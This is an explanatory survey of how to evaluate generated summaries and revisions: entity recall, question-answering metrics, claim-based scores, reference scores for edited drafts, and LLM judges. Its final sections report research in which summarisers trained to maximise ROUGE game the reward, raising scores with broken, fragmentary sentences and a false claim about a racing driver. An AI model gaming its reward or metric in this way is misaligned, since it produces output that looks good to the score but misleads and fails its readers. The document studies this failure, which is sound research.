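The editors, however, complained about problems that a count of names can't detect. Seven of the ten said that STORM's articles sounded emotional or not neutral. When editors preferred the other system, it was often because STORM had connected facts in ways that its sources didn't support. An article that links two real people in this way still gets credit for both names.

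In *RAPID*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) present a rival system and criticise STORM's outline scores. Entity recognisers detect names, but many important headings are words like "Background". In extreme cases, the human outline contains no entities, so there is nothing to recall. Gu and colleagues also argue that soft recall can make outlines look better than they are because it lacks normalisation, which would keep its values on a sensible scale. STORM's own results suggest that soft recall does little to distinguish good outlines from mediocre ones. An outline that GPT-4 wrote without any research scored 87.7%, compared with 92.7% for STORM's.

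Gu and colleagues instead count section titles that exactly match those in the human article. By this measure, STORM with GPT-4o had an outline recall of only 11.1% on a newer set of topics. Exact matching is too strict, however, since it treats "Early life" and "Childhood" as different.

For whole articles, they kept STORM's entity recall and even the same recogniser.

| Underlying model | Entity recall, STORM | Entity recall, RAPID |
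|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 12.0% |

STORM has higher entity recall on two of the three models, but ten volunteers who compared articles on 20 topics preferred RAPID's by 27 choices to 13. The comparison is loose, because the entity scores cover 100 topics rather than 20 and the gaps between them are small. The volunteers also reported an error that should lower entity recall: STORM was asked for an article on the album *Vultures 1* and researched the birds instead. An article about the wrong subject will share few names with one about the right subject, but a single failure like this barely changes an average over 100 topics.

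#### Why choose recall?

In *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) chose recall over precision or F1. They argue that no version of a Wikipedia article is definitive, so a system should not lose points for including more than the human authors did.

The argument is strong for one of their datasets, WikiStart, which consists of short Wikipedia articles that editors have flagged for expansion. The human versions average 249 words and 25 entities, while those by Yu and colleagues' system, MOG, average 2,049 words and 131 entities. Even if an average MOG article included all 25 entities from the human version, its precision would be only 19%, which would penalise the system for the expansion that editors had asked for.

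Recall doesn't measure most of the new article. MOG's articles contained 31% of the entities in the human articles, or about eight out of 25. Roughly 120 of the 131 entities in a typical MOG article therefore had no effect on the score, whether they were valuable additions or padding.

Recall also depends on the length of the reference. Yu and colleagues tested MOG on STORM's original dataset too, where the human articles average 2,430 words. MOG wrote longer articles with more entities there than on WikiStart, but its entity recall was only 19%. A short reference probably sticks to the basic facts, which a long article is likely to include.

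Besides recall, Yu and colleagues check whether cited sources support each sentence, and they compare the number of entities with the number of words. On WikiStart, MOG's articles were 22% longer than those of a simpler search-based system but named 79% more entities, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. These measures don't show whether readers want that many names.

### More names in the same space

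Adams and colleagues came close to testing this directly by having GPT-4 add entities in each of four rewrites while keeping the length nearly constant. Their prompt, Chain of Density, also barred GPT-4 from dropping any entity already in the summary, so it had to merge sentences and cut filler to make room.

For each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, four of the paper's authors read the five versions in shuffled order and chose the best. GPT-4 separately rated the versions from 1 to 5.

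| Rewrites | Entities per token | First-place votes | Informativeness (GPT-4) | Coherence (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 |
| 1 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 |
| 3 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 |

The last version always has the most entities, but it received fewer votes than any other rewrite. Although the version with one rewrite got the most votes, 61% of votes went to versions with two or more, and the median vote went to the version with two. That version's density of 0.148 is very close to the 0.151 of human-written summaries, and Adams and colleagues conclude that readers prefer about that level. Votes may have fallen off because, according to GPT-4's ratings, the summaries stopped becoming more informative after the third rewrite and became less coherent at every step.

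The evidence for a precise best density is weak. Agreement among the four raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.112, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One rater most often chose the version with three rewrites, while another ranked the version with one rewrite first 43% of the time. The raters had also designed the study, and they never compared these summaries with the human-written ones. We can learn little about ordinary summaries from the original version's poor result, because the model had been told to include filler.

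Two of the paper's examples show why no single entity density suits every summary. One summary reports the football pundit Gary Neville's criticism of a referee who denied Newcastle a penalty. A rewrite added the opposing team, Liverpool, and its goalscorers, and the raters preferred it because those names help explain the match. Another summary is about a cyberattack on the French television network TV5Monde. Its rewrite added France's culture ministry and the Wallonia-Brussels Federation, a partner of the network, but shortened the account of the attack to an awkward phrase, and the raters preferred the earlier version. Both rewrites raised the entity count, which gives a minor partner organisation the same weight as the team that won the match.

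### Asking questions about the text

A metric can check what a text says about a name by asking questions. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, propose a metric of this kind called QAEval:

1. A program picks out noun phrases in the reference text, such as "Mayor Per Lind".
2. A language model writes a question that each phrase answers, such as "Who closed the bridge after the flood of 1931?"
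3. Another model tries to answer the question using only the text under evaluation, or marks it as unanswerable.
4. The program compares the answer with the original phrase. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, and one version of the metric gives partial credit for shared words.

The bridge text with the extra facts contains an answer to the example question, "the mayor", which earns partial credit, while the text with the extra names contains no answer. A question about who sued whom would also distinguish between the true and false Acme texts.

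The study also estimates how much information names alone can capture. One of the researchers wrote 801 questions about 20 reference summaries and compared them with the content that human annotators had marked in those summaries. Questions whose answers were named entities covered 57% of the marked content, while questions about noun phrases in general covered 91%. A metric that used only questions about names would therefore miss about 43% of the marked content, even if it included a good question for every name.

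On the SummEval ratings of news summaries, QAEval ranked whole systems much better than ROUGE-1 did. Its Kendall's tau with experts' relevance ratings was 0.77, against 0.50 for ROUGE-1. It was hardly better at ranking summaries of the same article, at 0.22 against 0.20. Deutsch and colleagues think the question-answering model's errors average out over thousands of questions but not over the few about a single summary.

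Some of the errors occur when the program checks the answers. In one case, the expected answer was "The February assassination" and the model answered "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri". Both refer to the same event, but word matching gives little or no credit, much as a name-matching rule misses "the mayor". On a small sample of older summaries, the summary-level tau rose from 0.26 to 0.59 when a person answered the questions and checked the answers. Today's models are much better at both tasks, so they may now achieve some of that gain without a person.

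### Counting claims

Another approach breaks texts into short factual claims. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) retrieves documents about a question and uses a language model to extract a list of reference facts from them. A judge model then checks which of those facts a response contains (recall) and which of the response's claims the documents support (precision).

They also deal with importance. The judge rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, and a formula combines the two ratings into a weight:

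- weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered ÷ total weight of all reference facts

If three facts have weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, a response that covers only the last two has an ordinary recall of 67% but a weighted recall of 50%. Unlike entity recall, weighted recall falls further when a response leaves out the most important fact than when it leaves out a detail.

Longer responses can still gain recall, but they can also lose precision, so it helps to measure both. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every reference fact. It had the highest recall of six models, 44.4%, and the lowest precision, 28.6%. GPT-4o mini made about five claims per reference fact and had nearly the same recall, 42.6%, with the highest precision, 38.6%.

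Scoring on precision alone would favour shorter articles. In Gu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, a basic search-based system produced 129 claims per article with a precision of 56.8%, while RAPID produced 448 with a precision of 48.8%. Gu and colleagues therefore also report a score with a target of 300 claims for every article. Jafari and colleagues object to fixed targets in general, because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the reader wants.

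Their own method has a related weakness, since it can only look for facts in the documents it retrieved. The reference lists averaged between seven and eleven facts per question, and a response gets no recall credit for anything else. The retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the models' claims. Some of these claims were presumably false, but others may have been true. *LongRecall* (2025), which breaks the scoring of long answers into smaller steps, still treats completeness in fully open-ended writing as an unsolved problem.

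The weights also depend on a language model's ratings of importance, and systems can game claim-based scores too. Even with perfect weights and no gaming, these methods would not measure readability. A bare list of true, important claims could get full marks for both precision and weighted recall, and the emotional tone that bothered seven of the ten Wikipedia editors would not lower an article's score.

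## Can a score against a reference show that a revision improved the draft?

A score against a reference usually can't show that a revision improved the draft. Unlike a summary, which is written from scratch, a revision starts from a draft that already shares most of its words with the reference, typically the author's own later version. The draft therefore scores high on overlap before anyone improves it, and most changes can only lower that score.

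Suppose the reference is an author's revision of a 100-word draft. It also has 100 words and shares 85 of them with the draft, so the draft's ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.85. Replacing a word in the draft raises the score by 0.01 only if the author also replaced that word and the new word is one the author used. Replacing one of the 85 shared words normally lowers it by 0.01. If an editor replaces 20 words, including ten of the 15 that the author replaced, and chooses the author's wording four times, the score falls to 0.79, even though the editor found two thirds of the words the author wanted to change.

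Scoring the unchanged draft as if it were a revision, known as the no-edit baseline, is a simple way to see how much this matters.

### Scoring the unchanged draft

*CASIMIR* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of scientific papers whose authors posted several versions on OpenReview, a public reviewing site. Its creators had three models revise sentences from the earlier versions and scored the results against the authors' own revisions.

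| Output | ROUGE-L | BLEU | SARI | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft unchanged | 74.2 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 94.5 |
| IteraTeR-PEGASUS | 73.3 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 95.9 |
| CoEdIT | 70.9 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 96.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 73.0 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 92.8 |

BLEU is an older overlap score from machine translation, and SARI, explained below, is a score for edited text. The unchanged sentences scored highest on ROUGE-L and BLEU, even though the models had an unfair advantage, because when a sentence needed several kinds of change, the researchers generated a revision for each kind and kept the one with the highest score. But nobody rated the revisions, and the models were fairly weak, so they may really have made the sentences worse.

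A later study by the same group, *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2025), added human judgements. The team took 258 paragraphs from *ParaRev* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of paragraphs that scientists had revised, with instructions describing the revisions. Six models revised each paragraph according to each of its two instructions, producing 3,096 revisions, which the team arranged in 1,548 pairs. Volunteer researchers judged whether each revision followed its instruction, whether it was acceptable, and which revision in each pair was better.

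The study's evaluators preferred GPT-4o's revisions most often, in 58% of its comparisons. Yet those revisions scored 68.2 on ROUGE-L, while the unchanged paragraphs scored 78.3. Every similarity metric in the study except GLEU ranked the unchanged paragraphs above the revisions from all six models.

The volunteers compared revisions with each other, not with the drafts, so their preferences don't directly show that GPT-4o's versions were improvements. Still, leaving a paragraph unchanged doesn't follow the instruction at all. A team that accepted rewrites only when ROUGE-L rose would reject many revisions that did what the author asked.

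### Agreement with readers

In the same study, Jourdan and colleagues tested whether automatic scores could pick the revision that people preferred. The table gives their figures from January 2026, when they corrected an error in their accuracy calculations. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which a method gave the same answer as the volunteers, counting ties. Kappa is Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

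| Method | Compares the revision with | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, choosing between two revisions | draft and instruction | 56.4% | 0.25 |
| ParaPLUIE | draft | 55.1% | 0.22 |
| GLEU | draft and reference | 50.4% | 0.14 |
| BETS | draft | 49.2% | 0.13 |
| SARI | draft and reference | 46.5% | 0.07 |
| BERTScore | reference | 44.5% | 0.03 |
| LLM judges, grading each revision separately | draft and instruction | 43.6% | 0.18 |
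| ROUGE-L | reference | 41.4% | −0.01 |
| BLANC | draft | 35.7% | −0.08 |
| Random answers | – | 33.4% | 0.00 |

The LLM judges are language models prompted to evaluate the revisions, and their figures are averages over five models. ParaPLUIE uses a language model to check whether a revision keeps the draft's meaning. BETS comes from research on text simplification and combines measures of simplicity and preserved meaning. BLANC was designed to evaluate summaries.

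ROUGE-L matches the volunteers' judgements slightly less often than a coin toss between the two revisions would. The volunteers called a tie in about 15% of pairs, so a coin toss, which never gives a tie, would be right about 43% of the time. ROUGE-L does better than random answers only because random answers include too many ties.

None of the methods could have come close to 100%, because people disagree about revisions too. When two volunteers judged the same pairs, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.33. By that standard, the LLM judges' kappa of 0.25 is fairly good.

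The averages also hide large differences between kinds of pairs:

- In 530 pairs, one revision followed the instruction and the other did not. LLM judges who chose between the two were right 82% of the time.
- In 214 pairs, both revisions followed the instruction but only one was acceptable. Here the similarity metrics beat the LLM judges.
- In 575 pairs, both revisions were acceptable and the volunteers preferred one. No method did well.

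The 214 pairs are the best evidence for using a reference. If both models have attempted the right change, closeness to the author's version may help show which of them got it right. However, LLM judges were no more accurate at choosing between two revisions when they also saw the author's revision (56.3%, compared with 56.4% without it).

The 575 pairs are probably the most relevant to someone deciding whether to accept a polished version of an already decent draft, and the scores are least useful on those pairs.

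#### Light and heavy edits

Overlap scores favour light edits, while LLM judges seem to favour heavier ones. To measure how much each model changed the drafts, Jourdan and colleagues used edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The average ranged from 175 for GPT-4o mini to 343 for Mistral-7B.

Excluding CoEdIT, a specialised editing model that won only 3% of its comparisons, three of the five LLM judges ranked the other five models exactly in order of edit distance, with the heaviest editor first. The volunteers nearly reversed that order, ranking GPT-4o's revisions first and Mistral-7B's last, and Kendall's tau between their ranking and edit distance was −0.6. With only five models, this could be a coincidence, and the judges might have ranked heavy edits higher because they fix more. But it is a reason to be cautious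 about an LLM judge's high rating of a sweeping rewrite.

Mistral-7B, acting as a judge, chose the first revision in 82% of pairs, while the volunteers chose it in 44%. When the judges graded each revision separately from 1 to 5, they often gave both revisions in a pair the same grade, which explains much of their low accuracy. These models are now old, and the study used only one prompt, so current judges may well do better.

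### Scores that look at the draft

ROUGE ignores the draft, so it can't distinguish a word that a reviser chose from a word that was there already. SARI, a score from research on simplifying text, compares three texts: the draft, the output and the reference. It looks separately at what the output adds, keeps and deletes:

- Added words: precision is the share of the output's new words that the reference also adds. Recall is the share of the reference's new words that the output also adds.
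- Kept words: precision is the share of the words kept by the output that the reference also keeps. Recall is the share of the words kept by the reference that the output also keeps.
- Deleted words: precision is the share of the output's deletions that the reference also makes.

SARI is the average of the three results:

- SARI = (F1 for additions + F1 for kept words + precision for deletions) ÷ 3

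The full score does this for runs of one to four words. Some papers use F1 for deletions as well.

The table uses an invented draft, "Our test failed because the sensor was not working correctly", and the reference "Our test failed because the sensor was faulty", and scores single words only. A text that deletes nothing has no deletion precision, since calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero, so a scorer has to assign a value. The last two columns show SARI with that value set to 0 and to 1.

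| Output | ROUGE-1 F1 | SARI (0) | SARI (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft unchanged | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| "A broken sensor made our test fail" | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "Our test failed because the sensor was not" | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

ROUGE scores the unchanged draft far higher than the good rewrite. SARI scores the rewrite slightly higher if deleting nothing earns 0, but far lower if it earns 1. This choice seems to matter in practice. An unchanged text adds and deletes nothing, so its SARI can't exceed 33.3 out of 100 without credit for these empty operations. The unchanged sentences in *CASIMIR* scored 61.4, so that scorer must have given such credit. SARI was also among the metrics that ranked the unchanged paragraphs first in the 2025 study.

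The third output is the same draft with its last two words cut off. It is not a complete sentence, but it has the highest score in every column because both deleted words are absent from the reference and nearly all the remaining words are in it. This is a known weakness of scoring against a reference. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) uses the same kind of truncation as a baseline, cutting the last 20% of the words from every sentence, and reports that it gets high SARI scores. Copying the sentence unchanged gets a high BLEU score instead.

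*Semi-Supervised Text Simplification with Back-Translation and Asymmetric Denoising Autoencoders* (2020) warns that SARI's reward for deletion can favour ungrammatical or irrelevant text. To counter this, it discarded versions of a model whose BLEU score fell below a threshold, then chose among the rest by SARI. The threshold was 20 on one dataset and 70 on another, so it needs tuning for each kind of text.

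SARI works better on simplification, the task it was made for. On single sentences, it has correlated well with human ratings of simplicity. *Document-Level Text Simplification* (2021) accepts that evidence but finds SARI unreliable on whole documents, and proposes a modified version called D-SARI. In the study of scientific paragraphs, SARI and GLEU matched the volunteers' preferences at least as well as LLM judges did when the instruction was to delete content. A reference helps with deletions because it shows which content the author wanted to remove.

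GLEU, which comes from grammar correction, also uses the draft. It gives credit for phrases that the output shares with the reference and subtracts credit for draft phrases that the reference changed but the output kept. In the sensor example, leaving "not working correctly" in place would lower the score. This penalty probably explains why GLEU did not rank the unchanged paragraphs first. GLEU also had the highest accuracy of the similarity metrics, but it still gives no credit for a good correction that the author didn't think of.

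### Edits that people made to improve a text

A more direct test is to check whether a score rises when someone edits a text to improve it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* on reward models, which are trained on human choices to predict which summary people will prefer. Labellers made small improvements to summaries of Reddit posts. A different labeller then compared the two versions without knowing which was edited.

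| Kind of edit | Smaller reward model chose the edit | Larger reward model chose the edit | People chose the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Made the summary longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The smaller model has 1.3 billion parameters and the larger one 6.7 billion. Overall, the larger model chose the edited summary almost as often as people did. That result depends on the mix of edits. The averages imply that about three quarters of the edits made the summary longer, and on those the model chose the edited version slightly more often than people did. When an edit shortened the summary, the model chose the edited version ten percentage points less often than people did. The model would therefore be less reliable for an editor who mainly cuts than the overall figure suggests.

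People rejected 14% of the edits too, including nearly a quarter of the cuts. Some of the edits may not have been improvements, so 100% was not a realistic target.

Stiennon and colleagues did not report ROUGE scores for these edits, but some of the summaries that labellers improved were the reference summaries themselves. The original reference gets a perfect score when compared with itself, so the improved version can never score higher.

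Very small edits could change the reward models' scores. Replacing "loved" with "liked" in one summary raised the larger model's score by 0.82. In another, about a woman who smashed the writer's phone, changing the loss of "a good friend" to the loss of "a good phone" lowered the score by 0.64.

Stiennon and colleagues also damaged summaries on purpose. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Swapped roles are also the error in the Acme and Borealis example, which ROUGE-1 can't detect. The models were worse at spotting other kinds of damage. The larger model preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The smaller model usually preferred a reference summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even though the posts came from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather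 than ask for advice.

### Successive drafts of papers

Researchers have begun to use drafts and revisions of scientific papers to test evaluators that need no reference text. In *Between the Drafts*, Chen, Weber and Dietrich (2025) gave a small open language model examples from published conference papers and had it evaluate successive versions of manuscripts. They report that it consistently recognised improvements from one stage to the next. Such a test assumes that later versions are better, which is probably true on average, but authors also add material to satisfy a reviewer or cut useful explanations to meet a page limit.

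Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, ran a larger test on 2,054 submissions to EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. Four open models scored each paper's first draft and final version using the conference's reviewing guidelines. At first, the two versions scored almost the same. Lu then removed the authors' names and affiliations from the final versions.

| Model | First draft | Final version with names | Final version without names |
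|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.85 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.66 | 3.70 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.99 | 3.97 | 4.01 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.81 | 3.84 | 3.88 |

Without names, the larger model of each family scored the final versions significantly higher than the drafts, while the two smaller models still showed no significant difference. Names had lowered the scores and hidden the effect of the revisions. This is surprising because earlier work had found that well-known authors or institutions can distort a model's evaluation of a paper.

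Even the largest gain, 0.12 points, is small compared with 0.5, the most common change when human reviewers revised a score after reading the authors' replies. Averaging over 2,000 papers can make such a small gain detectable, but it is little evidence that any particular paper improved. Lu also found that gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores to the same paper in a different file format, so if a team converts its draft and revision differently, the difference in scores could come from the conversion instead of the writing.

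Changing the judge can have a much larger effect. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of the same submissions. The share of papers they would accept fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Opus and 53 for Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers. If the provider updates the model between a team's scoring of a draft and its revision, the difference between the scores may come entirely from the update.

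A model judging published papers may also have seen them in training. Claude Opus 4.6 said it recognised 11 of the papers with known decisions and accepted all of them, when the researchers expected it to accept about five. A judge that recognises a published final version may therefore favour it for reasons other than its writing.

Rising scores are also hard to interpret when a language model has guided the revision. In simulations for *LLM-REVal* (2025), papers revised in response to reviews by language models got higher scores from such reviewers, with averages rising from 5.79 to 6.09 and from 5.66 to 6.02. But some human-written papers kept getting low scores from the language-model reviewers through several rounds of revision, although human reviewers had given them middling scores and a leading conference had accepted one of them.

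*APRES* (2026) rewrites papers and measures success as the revision's predicted impact minus the original's. An unchanged paper scores zero, so it can't count as an improvement. The researchers also asked people to compare the two versions, which is a useful precaution because the system is designed to raise its own prediction.

Most of these studies include only revisions that are supposed to be better, so an evaluator that always favoured the newer text would do very well. *CompareDR* (2026) avoids this by making three revisions of each of 40 research reports, one better, one worse and one of equal quality. Human reviewers checked the planned changes and then confirmed that the finished texts had changed in the intended direction.

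Their own evaluation method, which includes guidelines for comparing reports, sorted the revisions into better, worse and equal with a macro-F1 (the average of the three groups' F1 scores) of 64.2%. When they turned the guidelines into separate grades from 1 to 5, macro-F1 fell to 37.8%. In their breakdown by aspect of quality, overall accuracy fell from 56.9% to 40.7%. The drop was largest for readability, from 84% to 24%, though separate grades were more accurate on evidence. The LLM judges of scientific paragraphs were also more accurate when they chose between two revisions than when they graded each one.

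The comparison method recognised 80% of the improvements, but other methods were better at recognising revisions that made a report worse or left its quality unchanged. For each method, the researchers set the threshold for calling two reports equal at the value that gave the best macro-F1, so results on new reports may be worse.

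## What happens when a system is built to raise ROUGE?

Training a summariser to raise its ROUGE score usually does raise the score, but in the main experiments with older models, readers found the resulting summaries much harder to read. Results with recent language models are mixed. Overlap scores have sometimes worked well as a training target, mainly when the reference texts were better than what the model wrote before training.

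### How ROUGE becomes a training signal

Ordinary training doesn't use ROUGE at all. The model receives an article and the first few words of the reference summary, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then raises the probability of the word that comes next in the reference, by lowering this loss:

- ordinary loss = −(sum of the log-probabilities of the reference words, each given the article and the reference words before it)

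Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, give two reasons why this doesn't produce the highest ROUGE scores. During training the model always continues a correct text, but on a new article it has to continue its own text, so one mistake can lead to more. The loss also counts only one wording as correct, although an article has many good summaries. ROUGE is a little more flexible, since the right words can still raise the score when they are arranged differently.

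Training on ROUGE directly is difficult because ROUGE can't be differentiated. A neural network learns through many tiny changes to its weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss. A tiny change slightly alters the probability of each word but usually leaves the finished summary unchanged, so the ROUGE score stays the same and then jumps when one word replaces another.

The average ROUGE of all the summaries a model might write does change smoothly, because it depends on their probabilities. If p(y) is the probability that the model writes summary y, and r(y) is that summary's ROUGE score, then:

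- average score = sum of p(y) × r(y) over all possible summaries
- slope of the average score = average of r(y) × slope of log p(y), over summaries sampled from the model

The second line follows from the first because the slope of p(y) equals p(y) times the slope of log p(y). ROUGE enters the formula only as a number, so there is no need to differentiate it, and a program can estimate the average from samples. Policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning, uses this idea.

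Paulus and colleagues used a version called self-critical training, which repeats four steps for each training article:

1. The model writes a summary by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities.
2. It writes a second summary by taking the most probable word every time. This is the greedy summary.
3. A program scores both against the reference.
4. If the sampled summary scores higher than the greedy one, training makes it more probable. If it scores lower, training makes it less probable.

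The loss that does this is:

- self-critical loss = (score of the greedy summary − score of the sampled summary) × log-probability of the sampled summary

Suppose the greedy summary scores 0.35 and the sampled one 0.40, and the sampled summary has a log-probability of −60. The loss is −0.05 × −60, or 3. Raising the log-probability to −50 lowers the loss to 2.5, so training makes the sampled summary more likely. If the sampled summary had scored 0.30, the first factor would be positive, and training would make it less likely.

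Subtracting the greedy score makes the estimates less noisy without changing the average direction of training. Without the subtraction, training would make almost every sampled summary more probable, because almost all of them have a ROUGE score above zero.

The method gives one score to the whole summary. When a sampled summary outscores the one it is compared with, every word in it becomes more probable, including words that did nothing to raise the score. Over many samples the useless words should lose this advantage, but only if they lower the ROUGE score, and a sentence that breaks off halfway may not.

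### Higher ROUGE and lower readability

Paulus and colleagues trained a model on CNN/DailyMail with the ordinary loss, then continued training it with ROUGE-L as the reward, either alone or mixed with that loss. They had five crowd workers rate each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance (how well a summary captures the important parts of the article). The workers didn't know which summary came from which model.

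| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with the reward alone raised ROUGE-1 by 2.86 points, almost six times the half-point gain typical of new systems, but cut readability by more than a third. A team that looked only at ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L would have picked the least readable of the three models.

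In one example, the article is about Jenson Button, a racing driver who never started the Bahrain Grand Prix because his car failed before the race. The model trained only on ROUGE-L begins with two good sentences, mostly copied from the article, and then becomes incoherent. It writes "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain", followed by fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and finally single words, including "In" and "And".

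This summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.0, against 41.6 for the ordinary model's summary and 44.0 for the mixed model's. Its broken sentences help raise its ROUGE scores. The summary says Button has outqualified and beaten Rosberg, but the reference says this of Lewis Hamilton. Most of the claim's words are still in the right order, so they count towards ROUGE-L, much as they did in the false sentence about Acme and Borealis. Even the stray "And" counts towards ROUGE-1, because the word appears in the reference.

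Paulus and colleagues had expected some gaming, which is why they tried the mixed loss:

- mixed loss = γ × self-critical loss + (1 − γ) × ordinary loss

The ordinary loss rewards the model for predicting the next word of human-written text, so it discourages fragments that no person would write. Its weight is small because γ is set to 0.9984, but γ also has to compensate for the different sizes of the two losses. The self-critical loss contains a difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often only a few hundredths, so the ordinary loss can matter more than its weight suggests.

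The mixed model kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and had the highest ratings for both readability and relevance. But its advantage over the ordinary model was only about 0.3 points on each, and the ratings didn't cover accuracy. Its summary of the Button article reads well but contains the nonsensical claim that Button was someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

On a second dataset, of New York Times articles, mixing in the ordinary loss lowered ROUGE-1 only slightly, from 47.22 with the reward alone to 47.03. Ordinary training alone scored 44.26. Without ratings for these summaries, it is unclear whether the reward harmed them in the same way.

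When the reward was ROUGE-2 instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

### A repeat with a stronger model

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, repeated the experiment with a better summariser and added two scores based on question answering. They hid a named entity in a sentence and checked whether a question-answering model could recover it from the summary. One score measures how closely the model's answers match the hidden entities, and the other measures how much probability the model gives to the right answer.

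| Score | Before | After training on ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 42.24 | 45.62 |
| ROUGE-2 | 17.78 | 16.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.44 | 41.60 |
| Question answering, match | 14.91 | 13.64 |
| Question answering, confidence | 40.12 | 37.90 |

The gain looks narrow on these numbers. The model improved on the score it was optimising and on the closely related ROUGE-1, but the other three scores fell modestly. Someone might reasonably accept that trade-off.

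Three English speakers then rated the summaries of 50 articles. Readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10, and relevance from 5.82 to 5.48. The question-answering scores had moved in the right direction but gave little idea of how bad the summaries were. Scialom and colleagues report that a summary often starts well and then drifts into meaningless text, as in the Button example.

This result also makes the mixed loss look less dependable. Scialom and colleagues say they used a mixed loss for all their reward-trained models, yet this one scored lower for readability than the 2017 model trained on the reward alone. Different raters scored the two sets of summaries, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a drop of almost five points is hard to attribute to the raters.

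Scialom and colleagues also tried rewards that combined ROUGE-L with the two question-answering scores. They weighted all three equally in one version, and in another they chose the weights to fit the human ratings from the 2017 experiment, which gave question answering more influence. Because the questions can come from the article itself, the researchers could also train on extra articles without reference summaries. The table lists all seven models in order of ROUGE-1.

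| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.24 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| Combined, fitted weights | 42.71 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Same, with extra articles from the test set | 42.74 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Same, with extra Reddit posts | 42.75 | 6.60 | 6.26 |
| Same, with extra articles from the validation set | 43.00 | 6.40 | 6.75 |
| Combined, equal weights | 43.36 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L only | 45.62 | 2.14 | 5.48 |

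The models' order by readability is the exact reverse of their order by ROUGE-1. Some neighbouring models are too close for their order to mean much, but the top and bottom of the table are far apart. The relevance scores are more encouraging, because all five combined rewards raised relevance above the untrained model's 5.82, and the fitted weights did so with almost no loss of readability.

With the combined rewards, Scialom and colleagues could also give the ordinary loss more weight, and they got better results with γ at 0.5 than at the 0.9984 used in 2017.

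### Picking the summary with the highest ROUGE

Reinforcement learning changes the model, so it can produce text that the original model would hardly ever have written. In best-of-n selection, the unchanged model writes n summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Every candidate is an ordinary output, so the chosen summary is unlikely to be a string of disconnected words.

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with reward models they had trained on human choices. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, selected the summary that scored highest on each measure, and asked people to compare these with the reference summaries. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but the improvement peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models. Quality then declined faster as the number of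 samples grew.

The test gave ROUGE one advantage, because the program chose each summary using the post's reference summary, which a real summariser wouldn't have. If a program picks the closest match to the reference out of 2,048 candidates and readers still don't much like the result, the problem is the score or the reference rather than the search.

The figures below, from the same study, show how often each method, including ROUGE, agreed with a human labeller about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a method couldn't do well just by recognising the better model.

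| Model that wrote the summaries | Another labeller | Larger reward model | Summary length | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, ordinary training | 68.6% | 70.8% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| 6.7B, ordinary training | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B, trained on human feedback | 60.4% | 62.3% | 55.8% | 49.9% |

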